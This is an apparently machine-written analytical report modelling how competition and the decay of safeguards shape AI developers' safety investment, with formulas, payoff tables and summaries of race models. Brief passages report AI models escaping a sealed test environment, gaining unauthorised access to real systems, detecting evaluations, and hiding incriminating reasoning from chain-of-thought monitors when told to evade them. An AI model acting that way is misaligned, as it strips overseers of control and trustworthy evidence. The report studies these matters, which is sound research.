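# Competition and safety investment among AI developers when safety depreciates

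## Safety as a stock that wears out

Developers of large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, staff and technical lead. For each new model, they decide how much to spend on preventing harm. Staff time and computing power used for safety cannot also go into making the next model more capable. This differs from an ordinary budgeting problem because protections built for one model may work less well on the next. Developers therefore have to keep spending just to maintain the same level of safety, and the cost may rise with each generation. Researchers disagree about how competition affects safety investment under these conditions. Economics has established models of races, depreciating capital and rising costs, but no published model appears to combine all three for AI safety.

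### What developers buy

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts, describes most of what safety spending covers. During training, developers filter harmful material out of the data and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Before release, they test it for dangerous capabilities, and "red teams" look for ways around the safeguards, as an attacker would. Once the model is in use, filters screen its inputs and outputs, and monitors scan its chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. "Sandboxes", or sealed computing environments, limit what it can reach. Safety spending also covers security. Anthropic counts preventing theft and sabotage of its models among its main areas of safety work, along with safeguards, alignment (making the model itself behave as intended) and policy. Research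 supplies the methods for all of this work.

The investment cost, written *c*, includes the capability and product work that a developer gives up, as well as salaries and computing power. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features.

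Economists distinguish a flow from a stock. Safety investment (*I*) is a flow, the amount a developer adds in a given period, such as a year. The safety stock (*S*) is the protection it has at a given time from all its past work, in the form of knowledge, safeguards, tests and trained staff. A developer can have a large stock and a small flow if it relies on past work, or the reverse if it started late and is now investing heavily.

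Keeping a model safe can require continued investment after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The developer tests before release, but its red team keeps searching for holes afterwards because the pool of adversaries grows. The developer also buys "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on the ones it finds. It has to act before the estimated risk reaches a set limit. Without this continuing work, the argument would fail even if the model stayed the same.

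### How the stock wears out

The depreciation rate δ is the share of the safety stock that stops protecting in a period if the developer adds nothing. Three different processes contribute to it.

Safety work can become uninformative as models get stronger, even if nobody attacks it. For example, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) is saturated when most models score near the top, so it no longer separates them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary, says this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) raises the same problem for benchmarks that measure how well models refuse harmful requests, and proposes one that regenerates its questions as models and regulations change.

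Tests can also fail because a model can tell them from real use, which makes good behaviour in the test poor evidence about behaviour anywhere else. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The study measured whether models can detect tests, not whether they behave differently when they do, but developers can no longer assume that they behave the same.

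Monitoring tools have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra can control its own chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes the chain of thought less useful to a monitor. Most of that evidence comes from trials in which staff instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better and stays within its authorised limits more reliably, so the release increased one part of the safety stock and reduced another. The net effect of a new release can also be negative. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and found that the rate of violations fell in five families and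 rose in four.

The second process can wear down safety even without a new model, because attackers adapt, and so do ordinary users who want an answer that the model refuses to give. Developers mostly harden a model by training it on attacks that worked, which leaves it exposed to attacks nobody has thought of yet. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "cat and mouse" game and cite one crowd-sourcing effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also find that developers are gaining some ground, as reported success rates for one common type of attack fell between 2024 and 2025, though they stayed fairly high.

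Developers can also lose safety staff and tools. *AI safety shake-up* (Scripps News) reported that the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team resigned in February 2026. In July, OpenAI was to place its safety and research teams under one executive, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks that same month; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Departures are weaker evidence of wear than a saturated test is, because a successor can read the documentation and outsiders cannot see how much know-how left with the person.

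### What carries over

Some safety work remains useful when a developer moves to a new model, but some has to be redone. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and runs them against each new model to check that they still fail. These old jailbreaks cannot reveal new weaknesses, so for Astra OpenAI also ran fresh rounds of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers. Li and colleagues found the same difference within a single research tool. Their procedure for measuring whether a model can recognise tests works on any model, but the questions do not transfer. A set that draws out the ability well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

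It is less clear whether the most valuable category of safety investment, training that makes a model well behaved in the first place, has lasting effects. Anthropic ran an experiment in which its Claude model developed methods for fixing alignment failures, but acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Developers may be able to reuse a method on later models even if its effect on a given model fades.

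Developers' own rules link the depreciation of safety work more to new capabilities than to the passage of time. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) requires a further risk assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If capability gains are the right trigger, safety depreciates faster when developers release new models more often. A developer that loses 20% of its safety stock with each new generation loses 36% a year if it releases two generations in that time.

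### The arithmetic of upkeep

A single rule ties these quantities together:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*S*ₜ + *I*ₜ

Next period's stock equals what survives of this period's stock plus whatever the developer adds. Suppose the stock is 100 and the depreciation rate, δ, is 0.2 a year. The developer must then invest 20 units a year to keep the stock at 100. If it invests nothing, the stock falls to 80 after one year, 64 after two and about 51 after three. If it invests 10 units every year, the stock falls gradually towards 50, where annual depreciation equals annual investment. The units are illustrative, since nobody measures safety on a scale like this. The report discusses evidence on the real rate of decay later.

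A single δ also ignores the fact that not all safety work carries over from one model to the next. Suppose half of the 100 units are general knowledge that loses 5% a year, and the other half are tests and safeguards tied to one model that lose 35%. The average is still 20%, and after a year without investment the stock is still 80. After three years, however, it is about 57 instead of 51, and three quarters of it is general knowledge. The developer would still know a good deal about how to make models safe but would have few working safeguards on the model it was selling.

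### Two developers, one choice

So far this section has considered only one developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that speed is worth more when developers compete, and that when one company cuts safety work to move faster, the others fall in the expected ranking and have a reason to cut it too.

The smallest model of such a problem has two developers, A and B, who each choose once, at the same time, whether to invest in safety or cut it. Suppose investing costs a developer 3 and brings it 2 in accidents avoided and customers kept. It also brings the rival 2, through published methods and a better reputation for the whole industry. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

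| | B invests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A cuts | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both developers prefer mutual investment (top left), where each gets 1, to mutual cutting (bottom right), where each gets 0. But each does better by cutting, whatever the other does. If B invests, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by investing. If B cuts, A gets 0 by cutting and loses 1 by investing. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut. Mutual cutting is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

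The benefit to the rival is a spillover, meaning safety that competitors gain from one developer's work. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Spillovers are one kind of externality, a benefit or harm that falls on others and that the developer does not count. Most of the worry about AI concerns externalities that fall on the public, which does not appear in the table. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made with an AI system without the subject's consent, where the victim bears the harm and the product's price does not reflect it. Harm can also pass between developers. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were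 alarmed by OpenAI's use of a design called looped Transformers in Astra. They were less concerned about its effect on that model than about rivals, who were likely to copy and extend the design until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

The results in the table depend on the numbers chosen. If safety brought its own developer 4 instead of 2, and the spillover stayed the same, investing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This number is the private value of safety, *a*, which is what one more unit of stock earns or saves its owner per period. Much of the argument about competition is about how large *a* is.

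The table also leaves out time. Each developer chooses once and the game ends, so nothing can decay. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a published game between two companies that illustrates this gap. In each round, the companies earn 2.0 each if both develop unsafely and 1.0 each if both develop safely, and unsafe work also brings the finish line closer. There is no dilemma within a single round, but unsafe work adds risk that builds up over the race.

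Catching up is also missing. If the developer with a stock of 100 and δ of 0.2 skips two years of investment, it must add 48.8 units in the third year to end that year back at 100. Steady upkeep would have taken 60 units over the three years. If a unit always costs the same, skipping investment and catching up later is cheaper, but it leaves protection weaker for two years, and other people bear part of the added risk. The saving disappears once a unit costs about 39% more in the third year than in the first two. Costs may well rise this way, since Anthropic has found that improving its monitoring gets harder as models advance.

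A one-move game also cannot represent a broken promise, because it has no later date at which a developer could go back on its word or a rival could respond. Models with many dates can, and their results depend on whether developers commit to a plan at the start or decide again at each date.

Researchers hold four views on how competition affects safety investment. Many expect competition to reduce it, because a rival can get ahead while a developer works on safety. Others think that markets reward safety, as in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where an AI provider and the firms that build on its model both have reason to invest because accidents damage those firms' reputations or get them fined. A third view is that rivals can restrain each other through bargains, which each side keeps because the other could start racing again. The fourth is that only binding rules will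 work, although *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models regulation as a minimum on safety investment, warns that a weak minimum can make matters worse.

People who hold these views disagree about whether safety is like product quality, which buyers can notice and pay for. They also disagree about how fast the stock of safety decays, what it costs to replace, and whether a developer will keep its promise to continue investing when a rival pulls ahead.

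## How much a developer invests when safety decays and costs rise

A simple model illustrates how decay and rising costs change how much a developer chooses to spend on safety. It uses standard economic components and invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real company. It starts with one developer and adds rivals later.

### One developer

The safety stock changes at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *I* − δ*S*

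This is the earlier upkeep rule with very short periods. Because the loss compounds within the year, a δ of 0.2 removes about 18% of a stock without upkeep in a year, and a δ of 0.7 removes about half.

The economists Nerlove and Arrow used the same equation in 1962 to describe advertising. They treated advertising as an investment in "goodwill", a stock that raises demand for a firm's product and depreciates like other capital (Grabowski, *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, 1977). Goodwill depreciates because people forget (*Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales*, 2018), whereas safety depreciates for other reasons, such as stronger models and better attacks.

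Three more assumptions complete the model. Each unit of stock has the same private value, *a* per year. Investing at rate *I* costs (*c*/2)*I*² per year. The developer discounts the future at rate *r*. If *r* is 0.1, it values a payoff one year away about a tenth less than the same payoff today.

Because the investment rate is squared, doubling it quadruples the cost. With *c* at 10, investing one unit a year costs 5 and investing two units costs 20. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* also uses a quadratic cost, on the grounds that costs should rise with investment and rise more steeply when investment is already high.

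To find the best rate of investment, take one unit of safety added today. After *t* years only a fraction e^(−δ*t*) of it still protects, and discounting shrinks its value by a further e^(−*rt*). It therefore contributes *a* × e^(−(*r* + δ)*t*) at that date. Added up over all future dates, the unit is worth

*a* / (*r* + δ)

The cost of going slightly faster is *cI*, the slope of the cost curve. The developer should speed up until that cost equals what a unit is worth, which gives

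*I* = *a* / (*c*(*r* + δ))

The stock stops changing when investment just replaces what wears out, at *S* = *I*/δ.

Nerlove and Arrow's rule for advertising has a similar form. As Grabowski reports it, the best ratio of advertising to sales falls as the sum of the discount and depreciation rates rises. Nerlove and Arrow's firm pays the same price for every message and chooses a level of goodwill to maintain, whereas each unit of safety work costs the developer here more the faster it works, so it chooses a steady rate of work.

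Now put in numbers: *a* = 3, *c* = 10 and *r* = 0.1.

| | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of one unit of safety | 10 | 3.75 |
| Investment per year | 1 | 0.375 |
| Spending per year | 5 | 0.70 |
| Steady safety stock | 5 | 0.54 |
| Yearly cost of holding the stock at 5 | 5 | 61.25 |

The steady stock falls by almost 90% when safety decays faster, because two effects multiply. The developer invests less, since each unit is useful for a shorter time, and what it does invest disappears sooner. A developer that had to hold the stock at 5 would spend more on upkeep at the higher decay rate, adding 3.5 units a year at a cost of 61.25. But a stock of 5 earns the developer only 15, so one that is free to choose lets most of it decay.

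Under the formula, the decay rate also affects which kinds of safety a developer buys. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race between attackers and the financial institutions that run AI agents. If an institution removes a dangerous capability from its agents, attackers can never use it, however strong they become. A partial barrier has to strengthen as fast as the attackers do. Detection loses its value fastest, because the defender must repeatedly beat the attackers at their full strength. The paper is about finance and its parameters are illustrative, but the ranking also applies to AI developers. In the simple model, a unit of safety that never decays is worth *a*/*r*, or 30, which is three times as much as a unit that decays at 0.2 and eight times as much as one that decays at 0.7. A developer should therefore pay considerably more for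 durable protection where it is available.

Oddly, investment in the model does not depend on how much safety the developer already has. A newcomer with no safeguards and an established company with a large stock of safety both add one unit a year. This follows from the strong assumption that every unit of safety is worth the same, an assumption that matters a lot once there are several developers.

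### When costs and stakes grow

So far *a* and *c* have stayed fixed. Suppose instead that the cost *c* grows at rate *g*, because each generation of models is harder to test and monitor, and that the private value *a* grows at rate *k*, because more customers and revenue depend on the model behaving well.

A unit of safety bought today now earns more each year as the stakes rise, so its worth becomes *a*/(*r* + δ − *k*). This only makes sense if *k* is below *r* + δ. Otherwise the value of a unit grows at least as fast as decay and discounting shrink it, and the sum has no limit. Investment is then

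*I* = *a* / (*c*(*r* + δ − *k*))

with *a* and *c* at their current values. The top of the fraction grows at *k* and the bottom at *g*, so investment grows at *k* − *g*. If costs rise faster than stakes, safety effort shrinks every year, even though the developer is choosing sensibly at every date.

A developer that expects higher stakes invests more at first. With δ at 0.2, *k* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.2, it starts at 1.5 units a year, compared with 1 when nothing grows. But investment then falls by about a tenth each year, dropping below 1 after about four years.

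Neither spending nor the stock reliably shows whether a developer's safety effort is rising or falling. Spending grows at 2*k* − *g*, so it can rise while effort falls. If *k* is 0.15 and *g* is 0.2, the developer's safety budget rises every year and is 65% higher after five years, while the effort it buys is 22% lower.

The stock falls more slowly than investment. If a developer is in the steady state with a stock of 5, and costs start to rise at 0.2 a year while stakes stay flat, its investment falls 63% in five years. Its stock falls only 26%, because most of what remains comes from earlier years, when costs were lower. After ten years the stock is down by about 60%.

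*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study of tests for dangerous AI capabilities, reaches a similar forecast by different reasoning. It discusses models in which developers cut safety investment over time to some low level, which it attributes to competitive pressure, and it expects AI systems to overtake the tests that developers funded early on. In the simple model, the same decline can happen without a rival if costs grow faster than stakes, so a decline in safety effort would not by itself prove that competition caused it.

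The first qualification is that only safety gets more expensive here. If the price of computing power rises, capability work gets more expensive too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models racing developers who buy computing power for both purposes, and finds that a higher price can make systems either safer or less safe. It makes them safer when performance outpaces safety, meaning that a developer who scaled up both kinds of work together would end up with a less safe system. Expensive computing power then slows capability work more than safety work. In the opposite case, a higher price makes systems less safe.

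The developer in the model never buys safety early to avoid higher prices later. Each unit of safety is worth the same to the developer however much it already has, so a unit bought now does not replace one it would have bought next year. If the developer had to reach a given level of protection, rising costs would give it a reason to start early.

### The closest published model

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to this setup. It models one AI lab through an 18-month "takeoff period" that ends with the lab's AI surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. A regulator can change this split to minimize the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. However, it can reduce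 service to customers only by a limited amount and can delay each capability by at most 12 months. The limit on delay stands in for a rival that might overtake the lab.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales down the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding about 0.69 to the stock halves the hazard at every later date. Half of the lab's learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the returns to dedicating more diminish quickly. Doubling the safety share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

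Gan takes the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement rather than data. In that example the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict safety regime, which Gan represents as a one-year pause at the start. The probability falls from 75% to 58% if the regulator takes computing power from customers to raise the safety share to 14.8% throughout, and to 51% if it concentrates the safety work early for the same loss of service. Early work does better because the knowledge gained protects against all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less when the lab has little computing power and weaker models to offer them.

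In these results knowledge never wears out. An appendix relaxes that and lets the stock lose value as capability *F* rises:

d*S*/d*t* = new knowledge − δ × (d*F*/d*t*) × *S*

Here a lab's stock of safety shrinks in proportion to how fast the lab advances, so a lab that stopped advancing would keep all of it. This fits the evidence that safeguards fail mainly when a stronger model arrives, but it leaves out attackers who keep improving against an unchanged model.

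Gan works out a case in which half of the protection from early knowledge survives to the end of the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is then 87%, compared with 75% when knowledge keeps its value. Extra safety work also achieves less. Raising the safety share to 14.5% lowers the probability to 77%, compared with 58% when knowledge keeps its value. Total hazard over the period is a fairer measure when probabilities are this high, and by that measure the extra work removes about 29% of the danger instead of 37%.

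Decay also gives the regulator a reason to wait, because safety knowledge created later loses less of its value to capability growth before it is needed. In Gan's calibration, this effect is too small to change the order. By the appendix's formula, decay alone could make the best ratio of safety work to customer service rise over time only if less than about a third of the early protection lasted to the end.

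Decay hardly changes how the regulator should divide the lab's computing power. Among the fixed splits that Gan tested, the one chosen without knowing whether knowledge decays is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best split for the case where it does. In the simple model, by contrast, faster decay makes a developer cut its investment by more than half. The results differ because Gan's regulator has a fixed amount of customer service to give up and only decides how to use it, while a private developer sets its own budget and will cut it when safety becomes less worthwhile. Gan gives the lab no aims of its own, so the paper cannot show how much safety work a developer would choose to do.

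### Four developers

Published models with rivals leave out other parts of the problem. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has several competing model providers, but the stock that depreciates is capability, not safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race and takes the speed of safety learning as given. It sketches an extension in which players choose how much to invest in safety, with diminishing returns, but leaves the full version to companion work.

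Suppose the simple model now has four identical developers. Each unit of safety stock still gives its owner 3 a year, but it also gives each of the three rivals a spillover benefit of 1 and saves the public 6 in harm. A developer choosing alone counts only its own 3. Four developers choosing jointly would count 6 for each unit, and a planner who cared about everyone would count 12.

| Who chooses | Yearly benefit counted per unit | Investment per developer, δ = 0.2 | Investment per developer, δ = 0.7 |
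|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| All four jointly | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A planner | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |

The ratio is 1:2:4 in both columns and would be the same at any other δ, because the formula divides every benefit by the same *c*(*r* + δ), which cancels when two results are compared. Rising costs cancel in the same way.

Decay on its own is not a market failure. Even the planner invests less when safety wears out quickly, because safety is then a worse use of resources. Developers invest less than the planner because they ignore benefits to others, and in this model they would fall short by the same proportion if safety lasted forever. In the example, a bargain among developers could move them from 1 to 2 at most, because the public takes no part in the bargaining.

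The constant ratio depends on two assumptions. One is that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. If developers discount at 0.3 and the planner at 0.1, the planner invests 6.7 times as much as a developer when δ is 0.2, but only 5 times as much when δ is 0.7. The ratio falls because faster decay leaves less of the benefit in later years, so the difference in discount rates matters less.

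The more important assumption is that benefits are linear, so the hundredth unit of safety is worth as much as the first. If protection were instead complete at a stock of 5, further units would be worth nothing. At a δ of 0.2, developers choosing alone and the planner would then both end up with a stock of 5, so there would be no gap in the long run, although the planner would get there sooner. At a δ of 0.7, neither the developers nor the planner reach 5, and the planner again invests four times as much as a developer choosing alone. Faster decay therefore does widen the gap when benefits have a ceiling like this. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether there can be enough safety, and it is hard to see where the ceiling would be for models that keep getting more capable.

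Linear benefits also make each developer's best choice independent of what its rivals do, so it makes no difference whether developers commit to a plan in advance or decide again every year. This is no longer true if developers draw on a shared stock whose benefits level off, because each can then cut back when the others invest more.

### Where competition enters

Rivals affect a developer's investment by changing the formula's inputs, since the formula has no separate term for competition. These changes can raise or lower investment. The table starts from the case where δ is 0.2 and changes one input at a time.

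| Possible effect of competition | Change | Investment | Steady stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 5 |
| Safer products win customers | *a* from 3 to 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Falling behind costs more | *c* from 10 to 15 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Developers become less patient | *r* from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| New models come out twice as often | δ from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Competition can raise *a* if customers leave a developer after an accident or choose one because it is safer. How much of this reward reaches the developer depends on the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, only the firms that build on a model bear the cost of accidents. The model's provider negotiates an access fee with each firm, so it can gain from safety only through that fee.

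The payoff from investing in safety also depends on how rivals react. Grabowski notes that when a few firms share a market, the payoff from a firm's advertising has to include the response it expects from the others. If rivals match every safety improvement straight away, customers have no reason to switch, and *a* shrinks to the benefit of the accidents avoided.

When safety wins customers, an agreement among developers could raise or lower safety investment, depending on whether safety mainly helps the industry or mainly takes customers from competitors. Grabowski found that advertising affected market shares in four of the five industries studied, and concluded that it mostly moves buyers between brands within an industry. If safety works like advertising, one developer's gain is largely its rivals' loss. Suppose each unit of safety takes 0.5 a year from each rival instead of giving it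 1. Four developers choosing jointly would then count a combined gain of only 1.5 per unit and invest 0.5 each, half of what they invest when they compete, while a planner would still want 2.5.

Competition can raise *c* because the cost of safety work includes the capability work a developer gives up. Losing a month matters much more to a company that could lose its lead than to one with no rivals. If *a* and *c* both rise by half, the effects cancel and investment stays at 1. People who trust the market to reward safety are in effect assuming that *a* rises more than *c*, while people who fear a race are assuming that *c* rises more.

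A rival can also make a developer less patient. If a developer faces a yearly risk of 0.2 that a competitor will displace it and make its safety stock worthless, it should add that risk to its discount rate, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find an effect in the same direction. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety progresses at a fixed rate that neither controls, and a lower discount rate makes it easier for the firms to hold back.

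The last row of the table follows from Gan's appendix, where knowledge loses value as capability advances. If all wear works that way, a race that doubles the pace of new models also doubles δ. Investment falls to 0.6, the same as for the impatient developer, but the steady stock is half the impatient developer's because it wears out twice as fast. A race could therefore leave developers less safe even if it had no effect on *a*, *c* or *r*.

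*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the only published attempt to measure how much some of these forces matter. It extends the takeoff model to three competing labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, and labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, the labs finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months if a common rule set the same research share for all three in their joint interest.

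Gan then asks why labs would race that fast. At their racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates would justify passing up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but that figure depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

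These results suggest that the loss from falling behind matters more than impatience. But Gan did not observe how strongly labs respond to the prize. The paper sets that response to the level at which racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, which attributes to the contest everything that the other two forces don't explain. This version also holds safety effort fixed and assumes that safety knowledge does not decay, so it measures how competition changes the speed of development but not whether developers that speed up also cut their safety work.

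## The view that competition reduces safety investment

A developer that spends an extra month on safety gives its rivals a month to catch up. People who hold this view think this pressure leads even developers who worry about safety to cut safety work. A lab that expects a less careful rival to build the same system anyway gains little by holding back, and it may lose its influence over what happens next. Replacing careless executives with careful ones would not solve the problem, because the new executives would face the same pressure.

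In the simple model, this pressure appears as a higher investment cost *c*. Most published models, however, have no safety stock. In these models, developers choose how careful to be while competing for a prize.

### A race with one winner

Later work often starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes each team in this model as having a fixed capability *x* and choosing a level of safety *s*. Safety work lowers a team's performance to *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

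A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and team A leads team B by Δ. B can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below A's. It would then get about *s* − Δ, where *s* is A's safety level, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let A win. To stop B from undercutting it, A has to keep its own safety low enough that B gains nothing by trying. The highest level that works is

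*s* = Δ/*e*

or full safety if the lead is larger than *e*. If A leads by 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40%. If the lead is only 0.1, A's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 80%. A is no more reckless than before, but it has less of a lead to spend on safety.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1. Going from two teams to five reduces the average gap between the best two from one third to one sixth, which raises the average probability of disaster from 67% to 83%.

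More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities can also raise the danger. Suppose neither of the same two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. A small cut in safety rarely changes who wins, because the gap in capability is usually larger than the cut. Once both teams learn how their capabilities compare, the average probability of disaster rises to 67%, because the trailing team gives up all safety and the leader keeps only as much as it can while staying ahead.

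### What rivals know about each other

Emery and colleagues argue in a preliminary draft that this result about information depends on two extreme assumptions. The original model assumes that a developer with any lead in performance, however small, is certain to win the race, and that only the winner's AI can cause harm.

A later model drops the assumption that the developer with the best performance always wins, and lets chance play a part. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead in performance raises the odds of winning. The original model is the limit where decisiveness is infinite, so any lead guarantees a win. Under most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because developers gain more from cutting corners on safety.

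Revealing capabilities then has two opposed effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they discover they are close, they reduce safety precautions to get ahead. In a very decisive race the second effect dominates, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own.

In a less decisive race, public information usually makes teams more careful, the reverse of its effect in a more decisive one. Most teams can see that the race is not close, and they invest substantially more in safety as cutting corners becomes less rewarding. Teams that know only their own capability cannot rule out a close race, so they keep taking risks. Public benchmark scores could therefore make developers more or less careful, depending on how much a narrow lead is worth.

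Emery and colleagues then drop the second assumption and let the losers' safety count towards the total risk as well. They find that for plausible values, the danger grows with the weight given to the losers' safety. Losers are more often weak teams, which cut more corners than strong ones. Each team also has a reason to rely on the safety work of the others, just as each country has a reason to rely on other countries' cuts in carbon emissions.

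### How many firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays development.

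Dividing the same total resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed and less into safety. A company gains by overtaking a rival, but not when one of its own teams overtakes another. This incentive grows with the number of firms because each has more to take from the others. One of two equal firms has half the chances of winning and can take only the other half, while one of ten can take the nine tenths that its rivals hold. As firms shift towards speed, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

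Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms racing to build it. For example, suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 20% chance of being catastrophic. Each of *n* equal firms can then expect 80/*n* − 20 from AGI, which is 20 with two firms, zero with four and −4 with five.

In a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda gives an example of five firms that would all be better off if nobody built AGI. None of them gains by leaving, because a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of the prize. Its expected payoff falls from −4 to −20. This would also explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it. The example holds the risk at 20%, but in the published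 model the risk rises as the industry becomes more fragmented.

Larger budgets for every firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the same critical number of firms, the extra resources can also lower the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, because developers put some of them into safety. Above that number, larger budgets raise this risk.

The example suggests why the sign changes where it does. Larger budgets bring the end of the race closer. With two firms, the end is worth 20 to each on average, so a firm that keeps pace with its rival can expect a good outcome soon and has less need to hurry. With five firms, the end is worth −4 to a firm that keeps pace, so bringing it closer gives each firm a stronger reason to try to win rather than just stay level.

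Not every race model implies that more firms mean more danger. A year earlier, one of the three economists found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) that two competitors can be the worst case and that adding more makes developers less reckless. In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology.

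A developer that is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers end up with the same restrictions, and the developer that most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions can get. But a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many developers. In Polborn's formula, the gain from loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer however many there are.

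The most dangerous number of competitors depends on the size of the prize. Under the same formula, two competitors are the worst case only if the keenest developer values the prize less than avoiding a catastrophe. If it values the prize three times as much as avoiding a catastrophe, three or four competitors create more pressure than two. In both papers, a race between two developers is more dangerous than a single developer working alone. The papers differ on the effect of adding more rivals, and developers who think the prize is enormous are closer to the case where more rivals increase the danger.

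### Releasing too early

Safety work takes time as well as money, and a developer can save time by releasing a model before testing is finished. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice. Two firms each have a new AI that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or later. An early release shows the whole market whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw its AI if the technology is unsafe. A firm that waits can run private tests, which may be less reliable than an early release. If both firms are in the market, the one that released first has the larger share, for example because data from its users has improved its model.

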